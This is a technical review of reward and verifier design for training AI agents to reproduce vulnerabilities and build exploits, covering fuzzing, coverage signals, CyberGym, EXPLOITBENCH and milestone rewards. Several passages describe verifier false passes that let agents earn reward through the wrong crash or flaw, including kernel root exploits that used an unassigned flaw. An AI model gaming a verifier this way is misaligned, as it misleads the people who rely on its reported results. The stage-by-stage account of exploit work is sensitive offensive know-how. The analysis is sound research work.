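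The earlier comparisons also slowed the fuzzers down by passing each input to the program as a file and restarting the program every time. A faster mode can run 2 to 20 times as many tests per second. Nicolae and colleagues argue that the slower setup favoured the neural fuzzers, because they are much slower anyway and it held them back less.

### Early reinforcement learning fuzzers

In *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (2018), Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh presented what they describe as the first fuzzer to use reinforcement learning. The agent saw a short piece of a PDF file, 32 bytes in most of the tests, and chose how to change it. It could flip random bits, insert text from other PDF files, or shuffle, copy or delete bytes. A small neural network learned, through Q-learning, to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring. The reward was the amount of code the tested program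 ran, the time it took, or a combination of both.

Böttinger and colleagues tested their agent on pdftotext, a program that extracts text from PDF files, against a baseline that chose among the same actions at random. After 1,000 rounds, the trained agent earned 7.75% more than the baseline when the reward was coverage and 7% more when it was running time. Training on the combined reward improved running time by 11.3%. These figures measure reward rather than bugs found, and Böttinger and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

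This was a much easier learning problem than exploit development. The agent received a numerical reward after every mutation, and the fuzzer restored the original file before the next one. Each attempt was a single action, so there was no long search and no doubt about which action had produced the reward.

However, when the reward counted only code that no earlier input had reached, the agent did no better than random choice. It improved only when each input earned credit for all the code it ran, even code that earlier inputs had run. This is awkward because a fuzzer needs to reach new code to make progress. A likely explanation is that a reward for new code keeps changing. An action that earns a lot early on earns nothing once the fuzzer has explored that part of the program, so past rewards poorly predict future ones.

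Later systems used learning for smaller decisions within a conventional fuzzer. Several rely on a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options and gradually favours those that have given better results. Havoc_MAB uses one to choose mutations, and its developers reported significantly better coverage than with random choice. Nicolae and colleagues question that comparison because it involved running a newer fuzzer, AFL++, on programs built for the older AFL. *Clutch Control* (2025) applies a bandit to the mutations used in testing JavaScript engines. It also cites reinforcement learning systems that decide which seed to mutate next, generate valid programs for testing compilers, or test a browser's page-rendering engine.

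Fuzzers based on machine learning were still not widely used in practice in 2023, according to Nicolae and colleagues. Speed is probably a major reason. A standard fuzzer can run more than 1,000 inputs per second on many programs. If querying a neural network takes as long as 100 runs, the input it selects has to be more useful than 100 random ones.

### The rising cost of each new bug

Coverage feedback also becomes rarer as a search goes on. Böhme and Falk ran AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs and used the results to estimate what would happen with more machines. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines instead of one, LibFuzzer would need less than a minute to produce the crashes that originally took almost six hours. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time required exponentially more machines, and so did covering each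 additional piece of code.

They explain this with a simple model. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of different bugs found after *n* inputs is

$$S(n)=\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose one input in a million triggers one bug, one in 10 million triggers another, and one in 100 million triggers a third. The fuzzer typically needs about a million inputs to find the first bug, 10 million to find the second and 100 million to find the third. Real bugs are not spaced so evenly, but the fuzzer still tends to find the easy ones first.

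Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds no more bugs with 25,000 machines, then switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five new critical ones. After the company fixes them, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month.

Böhme and Falk estimated results for thousands of machines from recordings of ordinary fuzzing runs. They divided the times by the number of machines, assuming that machines could share discoveries without overhead, so real runs should need more computing than they estimated. Their model also assumes that a fuzzer draws its inputs from a fixed distribution. AFL and LibFuzzer change theirs as they learn, yet their measured results followed the same pattern. A language model could in principle avoid this pattern by working out which input it needs, but Böhme and Falk did not test one.

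### How well coverage predicts bugs

An agent rewarded for coverage will learn to find bugs only if coverage correlates with finding bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman tested for that correlation in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022). They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which contained 235 distinct bugs after duplicates were removed.

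Böhme and colleagues found a very strong correlation between how much code a fuzzer covers and how many bugs it finds. But coverage was much less reliable for choosing between fuzzers. When they ranked ten fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs found, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.38 after an hour and 0.49 after about a day, where 1 would mean the same order. Even when two fuzzers clearly differed on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of the programs.

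Some of this disagreement may have come from the bug counts rather than from coverage. *In Bugs We Trust?*, a follow-up by Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), tested how consistent the bug counts were. They repeatedly split a set of test programs into two random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. On the data from the 2022 experiments, rankings by bugs found agreed only weakly between the two halves, and coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, a set of programs designed for counting bugs, coverage and bug counts predicted the bug ranking on the other half about equally well.

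Rare successes are a poor measure of performance for much the same reason that they are a poor training signal. When a fuzzer finds only a few bugs per program, luck strongly affects the total. Branch coverage is a steadier measure because it counts thousands of branches.

These results support using coverage to compare fuzzers over many programs, but they are weaker evidence for using it to reward an agent. The fuzzers search for any bug anywhere, so covering more code gives them more chances to find one. An agent that has to trigger one particular flaw may gain nothing from covering the rest of the program. The fuzzers in these experiments also weren't trained against the coverage score that Böhme and colleagues used to judge them. An agent trained to increase coverage might learn to do so in ways unrelated to vulnerabilities.

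### Reaching faulty code without triggering the fault

Code coverage records that a line ran, but not the values it ran with. Suppose a program divides by *a* − *b*, where both are 32-bit numbers taken from the input, and crashes when the two are equal. Every input that reaches this line produces the same coverage, whether *a* and *b* differ by one or by a billion. If the values are random, only about one in 4.3 billion of these inputs causes the crash. Once the fuzzer reaches the line, it again has no feedback to guide its search.

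Code with a memory error may copy data into a buffer correctly millions of times and fail only when the data is too long. To cause the failure, an input must reach that code and put the program into the right state. Ordinary coverage measures only whether the input reached the code, so Lee and Brumley treat it as the lowest stage of success on EXPLOITBENCH.

In an earlier experiment that Böhme and colleagues cite, branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94% in the last two thirds of the fuzzing runs, but the fuzzer found more than half of the bugs in that period. An agent rewarded for increasing coverage would have received almost no reward while finding those bugs.

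Coverage is also a bad way to tell one bug from another. Many researchers have counted crashes as distinct if the inputs took different routes through the program. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) tested this method on cxxfilt, a small tool that translates names in compiled C++ code back into readable form. The method classed 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine patches fixed all of them. A trainer who rewarded an agent for each "unique" crash would have given more than 6,000 rewards per patch.

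### Giving coverage to a language model agent

A fuzzer uses coverage only to decide which inputs to keep, but a language model can also reason about why an input failed to reach a function. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes PAGENT, an agent built around this idea. PAGENT receives a program's source code, build instructions and the location of a suspected flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw.

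PAGENT starts with static analysis, which examines code without running it. It works out which functions the program could call from its starting point and ignores the rest. It then applies rules for 12 common kinds of vulnerability, such as buffer overflows and use of memory after its release. This produces a short report that lists the type of flaw, the faulty function, a chain of calls leading to it and the condition an input would have to violate. The analysis raises false alarms, and it doesn't work out what the input must contain to pass the checks on the way to the flaw.

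The language model reads the report and the source code and writes a candidate input. PAGENT runs the program on that input with a sanitizer. If nothing crashes, the model receives dynamic analysis from the run, including how long the program ran, where it started and how much of each function it covered. A very short run suggests that an early check rejected the input. The model revises the input and tries again until it causes a crash or runs out of attempts.

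One flaw was in GNU Binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, in code that deals with a particular type of chip. When the coverage report showed that inputs were reaching the code for a related chip instead, the agent corrected the part of the input that identified the chip. In another case, the agent saw that only about 10% of an important function had run. It concluded that the program had stopped reading the file early and traced the problem to a zero it had put in the wrong place. If it had known only that the program hadn't crashed, it would have had much less information to work with.

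Desai and colleagues tested PAGENT on 203 vulnerabilities from CyberGym and compared it with agents from the original CyberGym experiments. The counts for the last three agents in this table were calculated from the percentage differences the researchers reported.

| Agent and model | Information about the flaw | Successful PoCs out of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| PAGENT, DeepSeek 3.2 | Code location, static analysis, coverage | 130 |
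| PAGENT, DeepSeek 3.1 | Code location, static analysis, coverage | 86 |
| CyberGym agent, GPT-5 | Written description, stack trace | 56 |
| CyberGym agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Written description, stack trace | 55 |
| CyberGym agent, Claude 3.7 | Written description, stack trace | 38 |
| CyberGym agent, GPT-4.1 | Written description, stack trace | 21 |

The headline improvement of 132% is the increase from 56 to 130. The CyberGym agents had a written description of the flaw and a stack trace, which lists the functions active when a known PoC crashed the program. PAGENT had neither, although Desai and colleagues took its code location from the same kind of crash report. The comparison also changes both the model and the guidance, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the guidance.

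Much of the gain came from one project, Binutils, which supplied 105 of the 203 vulnerabilities. PAGENT succeeded on 64 of those, compared with 19 for the GPT-5 agent. On the 98 vulnerabilities from the other nine projects, PAGENT succeeded on 66 and the GPT-5 agent on 37. That 78% improvement is still large, and it is probably a better guide to how well the method would do on a more varied set of programs.

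Desai and colleagues also removed parts of PAGENT while keeping the model the same, which gives better evidence about the guidance. They report that static analysis increased successes by 132.9% for DeepSeek 3.1 and 57.7% for DeepSeek 3.2 compared with no guidance. Removing dynamic analysis from the full system reduced successes by about 25% for DeepSeek 3.1 and 42% for DeepSeek 3.2. These figures suggest that the older model benefited more from static guidance on where to look, and the newer one more from dynamic feedback on its failures. But elsewhere they credit a 132% gain for DeepSeek 3.1 to both kinds of analysis together, so it is unclear exactly how much each contributed.

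The experiment involved no training, since PAGENT gives coverage to the model only as an observation. It shows that coverage helps an agent correct its mistakes during an attempt, but it doesn't test whether coverage would work as a reward.

PAGENT's results also show what could go wrong in training. It produced 32 PoCs that crashed the patched version of the program as well as the vulnerable one. Some may show that a patch was incomplete. Others came from different flaws, which Desai and colleagues trace mainly to the coverage reports, because these led the agent to maximize coverage and run code unrelated to its target. Finding an extra bug is useful to a developer, but in training, a verifier that accepts any crash would reward the agent for triggering the wrong one. Even if all 32 were among PAGENT's 130 successes, excluding them would leave 98, still well above the GPT-5 agent's 56.

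## Deciding what counts as success

A verifier gives a false pass when it accepts an attempt that didn't do the task, as a check that accepts any crash would have done with some of PAGENT's inputs. It gives a false rejection when it rejects an attempt that worked. Whether a verdict is wrong depends on the task. If the task was to reproduce a particular vulnerability, an input that triggers a different flaw should fail, but the same input should pass if the task was to find any vulnerability.

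### Five ways to check an attempt

A captured flag is strong evidence that the agent broke something, because the agent can't guess a fresh random string or remember it from training. But the flag doesn't show how the agent got it. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 came from the intended flaw. A verifier that checked only the flag would have passed the other 90 too, a false-pass rate of 11.6% across the model's 778 failures. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rate would have been 9.3%. Checking only for the flag also causes false rejections. An exploit that works one time in three may fail on the graded run, and an agent that gains control but runs out of time before reading the flag file gets no credit.

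Checking for a sanitizer crash takes less work, since the verifier only has to run the program once on the submitted input. The most common false pass is a wrong crash, meaning one unrelated to the target flaw. In the eight-attempt CyberGym runs by Du and colleagues, GPT-5.5 reproduced the right flaw on 126 of 200 tasks and got no further than a wrong crash on another 20. Accepting any crash would have raised its score from 63% to 73%. These figures count only the best attempt on each task, so they leave out wrong crashes on tasks that the model eventually solved. Some attempts also inflated an input until the program ran out of time or resources, which can produce a wrong crash.

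Sanitizers miss many real flaws too. A missing permission check may let one user read another's files without any illegal memory access, so the program keeps running normally. Sanitizers can even miss some memory errors, such as a read that goes past the end of one object and into another valid object.

Two other methods try to link a crash to the named flaw. A two-build test runs the input on the vulnerable and patched versions of the program, and accepts it only if the vulnerable version crashes and the patched one does not. A signature match compares the sanitizer's report with the report from a known PoC, and accepts the input if both show the same type of error in the same place.

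The last option is to have a language model judge the attempt from its record, as ExploitGym does. A model judge can follow an argument about what caused a result. But the electronics company Xiaomi rejected model judges when training its own language models on vulnerability reproduction, because the same PoC received different verdicts on different runs (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026).

Even the ExploitGym judge that matched the experts on all 58 attempts could have an error rate of about 5%, because the sample is so small.

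| Verifier | What it establishes | Typical false pass | Typical false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured flag | The agent reached protected data | Success through another flaw | An unreliable or unfinished exploit |
| Any sanitizer crash | Some detectable fault occurred | A wrong crash | A flaw the sanitizer can't detect |
| Two-build test | The crash disappears with the patch | Another fault that the same change removed | A valid PoC that gets past an incomplete patch |
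| Type-and-location match | The crash resembles a known one | Another flaw of the same type in the same function | The right flaw, crashing somewhere else |
| Language-model judge | A model finds the record convincing | A plausible but mistaken account | An unfamiliar but valid route |

### Why rare success magnifies errors

Suppose a fraction *p* of rollouts truly succeed. The verifier wrongly passes a fraction *f* of the failures and wrongly rejects a fraction *m* of the successes. The share of all rewards that are undeserved is then

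$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+(1-m)p}$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 rollouts succeed, and a verifier passes every success but also 1% of the failures. It then rewards 100 successes and 99 of the 9,900 failures. About half of the rewards are undeserved, even though the verifier is right on more than 99% of rollouts.

For the opposite error, the share of all rejections that are undeserved is

$$\frac{mp}{mp+(1-f)(1-p)}$$

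The two errors mirror each other. The table below sets each error rate to 1% in turn, with the other at zero.

| True success rate | Undeserved share of passes (1% false passes) | Undeserved share of rejections (1% false rejections) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.001% |

On hard targets, false passes are therefore more dangerous than false rejections, which mostly slow training. If *p* = 1% and the verifier rejects one success in ten, the trainer needs about 111 rollouts per rewarded success instead of 100. If the verifier rejects half, the trainer needs 200.

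GRPO amplifies the effect of a false pass on a hard task. If eight rollouts all fail and the verifier wrongly passes one, that rollout gets the same +2.65 advantage as a real lone success. The usual filter discards only groups whose rollouts all get the same reward, so it keeps this one. If the true success rate and the false-pass rate are both 1%, false passes raise the chance of a mixed group of eight from 7.7% to 15%, and if the model can't solve the task at all, every pass is false.

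A false rejection usually does less harm there. If the verifier rejects the only success in a group of eight rollouts, all eight rewards are zero and the group contributes nothing to training. The harm is greater when the group contains another success. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, each success should get an advantage of about +1.73. If the verifier rejects one of them, that rollout gets about −0.38 instead, so training discourages the behaviour that worked.

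It also matters whether the errors are random. Suppose every failure has the same chance *f* of passing and every success the same chance *m* of rejection. The expected reward for a rollout with true reward *R* is then

$$f+(1-f-m)R$$

The constant *f* disappears when the trainer subtracts a baseline. If the trainer doesn't also divide by the standard deviation, the expected update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − *f* − *m*, or 0.99 in the example. The model still moves in the right direction on average, but the variance of the reward roughly doubles, so the trainer needs about twice as many rollouts to get an equally precise update.

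Real verifier errors are seldom random in this way. If a program has one easy crash unrelated to the task, a verifier that accepts any crash passes it every time, and training makes the agent better at causing it, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. Suppose the share of failures that pass rises from 1% to 10% while true success stays at 1%. The average reward rises from about 2% to 11%, which looks like learning, but 91% of the rewards now go to failed attempts.

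Inconsistency is a weaker objection to using a judge than is usually claimed, because a trainer can ask the judge three times and take the majority verdict. This cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8% if the errors are independent. Repetition won't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, and a repeatable rule that misclassifies certain kinds of crash has the same problem.

Combining different checks can help more. If ExploitGym's judge wrongly passed 5% of the flags that came from another flaw, GPT-5.5's overall false-pass rate would fall from 11.6% to about 0.6%. At a true success rate of 1%, the share of rewards that were undeserved would then fall from 92% to about 36%.

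### CyberGym's two-build test

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all from OSS-Fuzz. This Google service continuously fuzzes such projects and keeps an input that triggers each flaw it finds. In the main task, an agent gets the source code from before the patch and a written description of the flaw, and must produce a PoC. It can submit candidates to a script that runs the vulnerable program and returns the exit code and output, then revise them based on the results.

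Reproducing a known flaw is slow even for people. CyberGym cites estimates that experts take about five hours to do it from a public report, and that automated fuzzers need a median of 324 days to expose a flaw in OSS-Fuzz projects.

Wang, Shi and colleagues needed to isolate the patch to build the test. OSS-Fuzz rechecks each flaw as the project changes, which narrows the fix down to a single day. They searched that day's commits (recorded changes to the code) for the first one after which the original PoC no longer triggered the flaw. They used the code just before that commit as the vulnerable build and the code just after it as the patched build, then reran the original PoC on both.

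Since the two builds differ by one commit, most unrelated faults should crash both, so the test rejects them. Nobody has to specify what the right crash looks like.

GPT-4.1 produced the descriptions by rewriting commit messages. The researchers removed tasks whose messages were too vague or covered several fixes, and a manual check of 300 tasks put the filter's precision at 96%. They also prepared easier and harder versions of the tasks. At the hardest level, the agent gets no description and may look for any vulnerability. A two-build test for one target would be a poor reward for this open-ended search because it rejects an agent that finds a different but real flaw.

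Some of these wrong crashes were valuable. Agents trying to reproduce old flaws accidentally triggered 10 previously unknown ones, and their inputs exposed 17 or 18 incomplete patches (the paper gives both numbers). An incomplete patch may close the route that the original PoC took but leave another open. An agent that finds the open route has demonstrated the right flaw, but its PoC fails the test because it crashes both the patched and unpatched builds.

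### The case for matching crashes instead

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* argues that incomplete patches make the two-build test reject correct PoCs, and that changes between the builds that are unrelated to the bug can alter the verdict. For example, a commit might fix one flaw and also tighten a limit on file size. A large file that triggers a different flaw would then crash the old build but not the new one, and the test would wrongly accept it.

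Du and colleagues disagree and call the two-build test essential, because counting any crash overstates success. On two tasks, all eight of GPT-5.5's attempts ended in a wrong crash. But they also found evidence for Xiaomi's complaint. On three of their 200 evaluation tasks, even CyberGym's reference solutions crashed both builds. Du and colleagues suggest that the patch may not have isolated the described flaw. This result is a little surprising, since the CyberGym researchers had rerun the original PoCs on both builds to catch such cases. A program that behaves differently from run to run might explain the discrepancy.

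The test appears to fail rarely by either count. Three tasks in 200 is 1.5%, and 18 incomplete patches among 1,507 tasks is 1.2%. Both are minimum figures, because they include only the problems that agents happened to run into, and an incomplete patch affects only some of the valid PoCs for its task. Still, they are far below the error that the test prevents. Judged by GPT-5.5's best result on each task, about 14% of its apparent successes would have been wrong if a crash alone had counted as success. The known failures are also mostly false rejections, which are less harmful than false passes when success is rare. False passes from unrelated changes would worry a trainer more, but using adjacent commits should limit them.

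Xiaomi's alternative checks a submitted PoC against two details from the sanitizer report for the original PoC. The first is the type of vulnerability, such as a buffer overflow on the heap, the region of memory a program allocates from as it runs. The second is the crash location, which the researchers define as the topmost function in the stack trace that belongs to the project rather than to a system library. The submitted PoC passes only if both match. The check is a simple string comparison, so it takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time.

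Efficiency matters at the scale of Xiaomi's training, where each step used about 25,000 rollouts across all kinds of tasks. Matching also needs only the vulnerable build, so a trainer can use matching for flaws that are unpatched or whose patch is hard to isolate.

However, a crash signature identifies where a fault appeared, which may not be where the mistake is. Suppose several parts of a program call the same function to read bytes from a buffer. If two of those callers each lack a length check, both flaws produce the same type of error in that function, so comparing signatures would not distinguish them. The two-build test usually would, because patching one caller leaves the other broken.

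Checking the crash signature can also reject a valid PoC from an agent that fully understands the flaw, because one flaw can produce different signatures. A single mistake can corrupt memory that several functions use later, and the first function to fail may depend on the input. The reported error type can vary too. A read slightly past the end of a buffer may be reported as an overflow, while a read much further away may hit unmapped memory and be reported as a general access error.

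Xiaomi's researchers reduce this problem by telling the agent the exact type of flaw and the function where the crash must occur. This makes the task consistent with the verifier, but the agent no longer has to work out where the faulty code fails, which is part of the main CyberGym task. The researchers defend the change by saying that CyberGym's own descriptions are often too broad or wrong. Such frequent problems are hard to reconcile with the 96% precision in the manual check, although that check concerned whether the tasks were informative enough and may have missed some errors.

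They also say that CyberGym withholds the program's binary. This is partly right, because CyberGym's agents can still run inputs on the vulnerable program through the submission script. Xiaomi's agents get the compiled program and can examine it in a debugger, so they have more information when an attempt fails.

On the available evidence, matching is a reasonable choice for large-scale training on limited resources, but it isn't clearly more accurate than the two-build test. Matching's mistakes are repeatable, so an agent that finds a systematic false pass can keep earning rewards from it. Running both verifiers on the same large set of PoCs and having experts examine the disagreements would settle most of the dispute. Until then, a trainer could require both tests to pass where a clean patch exists, which would mean more false rejections but fewer false passes.

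### Root exploits through the wrong flaw

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search for Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user gain root. The search used an upcoming model and cost about $1.2 million at OpenAI's public prices. The agents were looking for new vulnerabilities, not being trained, but they faced the same question of what to count as success.

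The run took place in mid-October, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives the figures for each stage. One group of agents narrowed the search to about 7% of the kernel's code, and a second group read that code and proposed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 of them, or 74.7%. On machines with standard protections turned on, the last group produced 1,169 working root exploits. Many of these shared a flaw with another, so together they covered 948 distinct vulnerabilities. A trainer who rewarded every working exploit in such a run would have rewarded a repeat discovery about 19% of the time.

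A flaw that the agents failed to reproduce could still be real. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, 3% of the remaining findings came from incorrect analysis by the model. That could mean 3% of the 584 findings the agents failed to reproduce or 3% of all 2,308, but either way, mistaken analysis accounts for at most about 70 of the 584. Treating every unreproduced finding as a mistake would therefore have wrongly rejected many of the analysts' findings.

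It is easy to check that an agent gained root, but harder to check which flaw it used. In an early run, agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, and human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw. OpenAI's security researchers also review every exploit before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers, which is practical for hundreds of exploits but not for the thousands of rollouts in a training run.

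All 20 exploits gave the agent root, so a company looking for any way into its systems would want to reward them. But if the agent's task is to test whether one particular flaw is exploitable, they are false passes, because they provide no evidence about that flaw.

The one-in-ten error rate among claimed successes depends on how often agents succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the 200 claims came from 2,000 attempts. The 20 wrong exploits would then be 1.1% of the 1,820 attempts that didn't exploit the assigned flaw. If 1.1% of unsuccessful attempts also passed as successes on a target where only 1% of attempts truly succeeded, more than half of the claimed successes would be wrong. A better-defended target would probably also offer fewer accidental routes to root, so the actual share of wrong claims could be lower.

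## Partial credit for stages of an exploit

A verifier can also reward the agent for each milestone it completes, meaning a stage on the way to an exploit that a program can check and score. This partial credit lets rollouts that fail at different points receive different scores, while a pass-or-fail reward gives every failed rollout the same score. Someone has to divide the work into stages, find a reliable check for each, and decide how much each is worth.

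### Sixteen capabilities in five tiers

EXPLOITBENCH, the V8 benchmark by Lee and Brumley, divides an exploit into 16 capabilities and checks each separately. The capabilities fall into five tiers, numbered from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

| Tier | Capabilities | What they establish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | The submission runs the function and the lines that the patch changed |
| 4 | 3 | The flaw has a visible effect on the vulnerable build, such as a crash |
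| 3 | 4 | The agent has limited control over memory inside V8's sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | The agent can locate, read and write memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | The agent can redirect the program, and can run code of its own |

V8's sandbox is an area of memory that confines the damage from a flaw in the engine. An agent with a tier 3 primitive can alter data inside that area but can't yet touch the rest of the process.

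The agent receives the patch that fixed the flaw, so reaching the faulty code mostly requires reading the patch. For the higher tiers, the grader runs each submission three times, each time with a different memory layout, and credits a capability only if it works every time. Lee and Brumley accept that this rejects unreliable exploits. The agent keeps credit for a capability for the rest of the attempt, so it can develop each primitive in a separate submission.

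Agents don't always reach the tiers in order. In one run that Lee and Brumley describe, the agent built primitives inside the sandbox before it produced a crash that met the tier 4 check. Flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code as the program runs, rarely cause a crash, because they make the compiler emit wrong code instead. A reward that required a crash before giving credit for later stages would miss progress on those flaws.

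### Where the models stopped

Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The table counts the flaws on which a model reached each tier in at least one attempt.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
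| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eight public models and 41 flaws make 328 combinations. The models reached the faulty code in 322 of them, triggered the flaw in 135, gained some control inside the sandbox in 54 and got outside it in two. If only a full exploit had counted, all 328 would have scored zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have looked no better than Haiku 4.5.

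Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, got outside the sandbox on 21 flaws and ran its own code on 18 of those. GPT-5.5 ran its own code once, in a separate test that used OpenAI's Codex command-line tool instead of the benchmark's plain scaffold. It had already gained every other capability on that flaw with the plain scaffold.

Lee and Brumley think the public models stopped because of limits in their reasoning, not because they ran out of turns. The failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, which supports this view. They also argue that each new capability takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their averages don't show this. Mythos Preview first reached tier 5 after 63 turns on average, tier 3 after 139 and tier 2 after 206.

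Some later figures are slightly higher. On 18 May 2026, three days after the paper's date, Lee and Brumley's leaderboard listed Mythos Preview as having exploited 21 flaws to run its own code, and GPT-5.5 as having exploited two. Bugcrowd, Brumley's company, also reports two for GPT-5.5. Extra attempts may explain part of the difference, since the paper's results include only three of the five attempts Anthropic's models made at each flaw. It is also unclear who ran those attempts. Anthropic says it ran the Claude models and the benchmark's creators verified the results, but according to the paper, Anthropic took no part in the measurements.

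Scores from this benchmark are easy to misread as success rates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the leaderboard's mean capability, which is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 out of 16 on the May leaderboard, or 34%, but ran its own code on only 5% of the flaws. A model that gained every capability below tier 1 on every flaw would score 87.5% without completing an exploit. One aggregator's page on Lee and Brumley's benchmark lists Claude Fable 5 at 0.78 and describes this as the share of challenges solved, but it is more likely a mean capability score. The same may be true of the 78.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which case Sol completed exploits less often than that number suggests. GPT-6 Astra's 100% means that it completed an exploit for every flaw, whichever measure was used.

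### Stages in capture-the-flag challenges

The hardest stage depends on the target. Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3 on 28 capture-the-flag challenges from recent competitions, allowing three one-hour attempts at each challenge (*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, poster, 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy). Two experienced evaluators read the logs of each failed run and identified the last stage the agent had completed.

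| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Confirmed it with a PoC | 26 | 26 |
| Learned where code or data sat in memory | 15 | 18 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

Both agents failed most often at the stage where they had to find memory addresses, which the operating system randomizes to make exploits harder. Claude Code got past this stage in only four of the 17 challenges it failed, and Codex in two of the 12 it failed.

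When Fujiwara and colleagues doubled the time limit to two hours on the unsolved challenges, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts, but the result is still a reason to be careful about extending Lee and Brumley's conclusion to easier targets.

The failures also show how a milestone reward could mislead an agent. In one challenge, Codex gained control over where the program would go next before it knew any valid address to send it to. The attempt crashed and Codex had to redesign the exploit from scratch, but a reward for the furthest stage reached would have scored that attempt highly.

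In another challenge, Claude Code triggered the flaw correctly but in a way that damaged the program's records of free memory, and every later step failed. Partial credit for triggering the flaw would have reinforced this unsuccessful approach. Fujiwara and colleagues recommend splitting exploitation into sub-goals that the agent must verify before moving on, and giving it tools to inspect the program's memory at each stage. They did not test whether rewarding those sub-goals would improve training.

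### Using the stages as a reward

Lee and Brumley suggest that their grader would suit reinforcement learning because the same submission with the same random seed always gets the same result. They did not train a model with it, so the benchmark measures capability but does not show whether its stages would help an agent learn.

GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, so partial credit is useful only when those rollouts reach different stages. In their results, on flaws where a model reached tier 3 at least once in three attempts, about 60% to 80% of its attempts reached it. If each rollout had a 70% chance of reaching the tier, about 94% of groups of eight would include both successes and failures at that tier. For Claude Opus 4.7, partial credit could then provide a training signal on 12 flaws where a pass-or-fail reward would provide none.

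On another 17 flaws, Opus 4.7 never got past the easiest stage, reaching the code. It reached the code in 122 of its 123 attempts across all the flaws, so the rollouts in a group on one of those 17 would nearly always get the same score, and partial credit would give the trainer almost nothing to compare.

Lee and Brumley also tested reminders during an attempt, such as a prompt to submit work after 50 turns without a submission. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13 without them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight. Lee and Brumley advise against using reminders in training because the model could come to depend on them.

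### Mastermind's milestone reward

Mastermind, a system Du and colleagues described in July 2026, was trained on such milestones. It splits the agent into two models, a planner and an executor, and trains only the planner. The planner writes a short strategy covering where to look in the code, what kind of input to build and how to check the result. The executor carries out the strategy by running commands and submitting PoCs.

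This division shortens the text to which the trainer must assign credit. A strategy is typically 700 to 1,100 tokens long, with a maximum of 2,000, while an executor rollout can use hundreds of thousands. The advantage therefore applies to the plan rather than to every command, although a good plan can still score badly if the executor carries it out poorly.

The planner is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Du and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of revised strategies, then trained it with GRPO on 260 CyberGym tasks, using GPT-5.4 mini as the executor. For each task, the planner writes 16 strategies in two groups of eight. Each strategy in a group is based on a different hint, such as looking for mistakes in how the program reads a file format or starting from the project's existing test files. The executor gets 15 minutes per strategy. One pass through the tasks takes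 4,160 rollouts, which form 520 groups and allow at most 130 updates.

Du and colleagues score each rollout by the furthest of eight milestones it reaches, numbered 0 to 7. They judge milestones 0 to 3 from the record of the agent's actions and the rest from CyberGym's own output. The reward is

$$R=\log(1+r)+\gamma f+s$$

where *r* is the raw score for the milestone, *f* is a bonus between 0 and 1 for a short strategy, γ is a fixed weight, and *s* is a penalty for rollouts that time out or produce invalid output.

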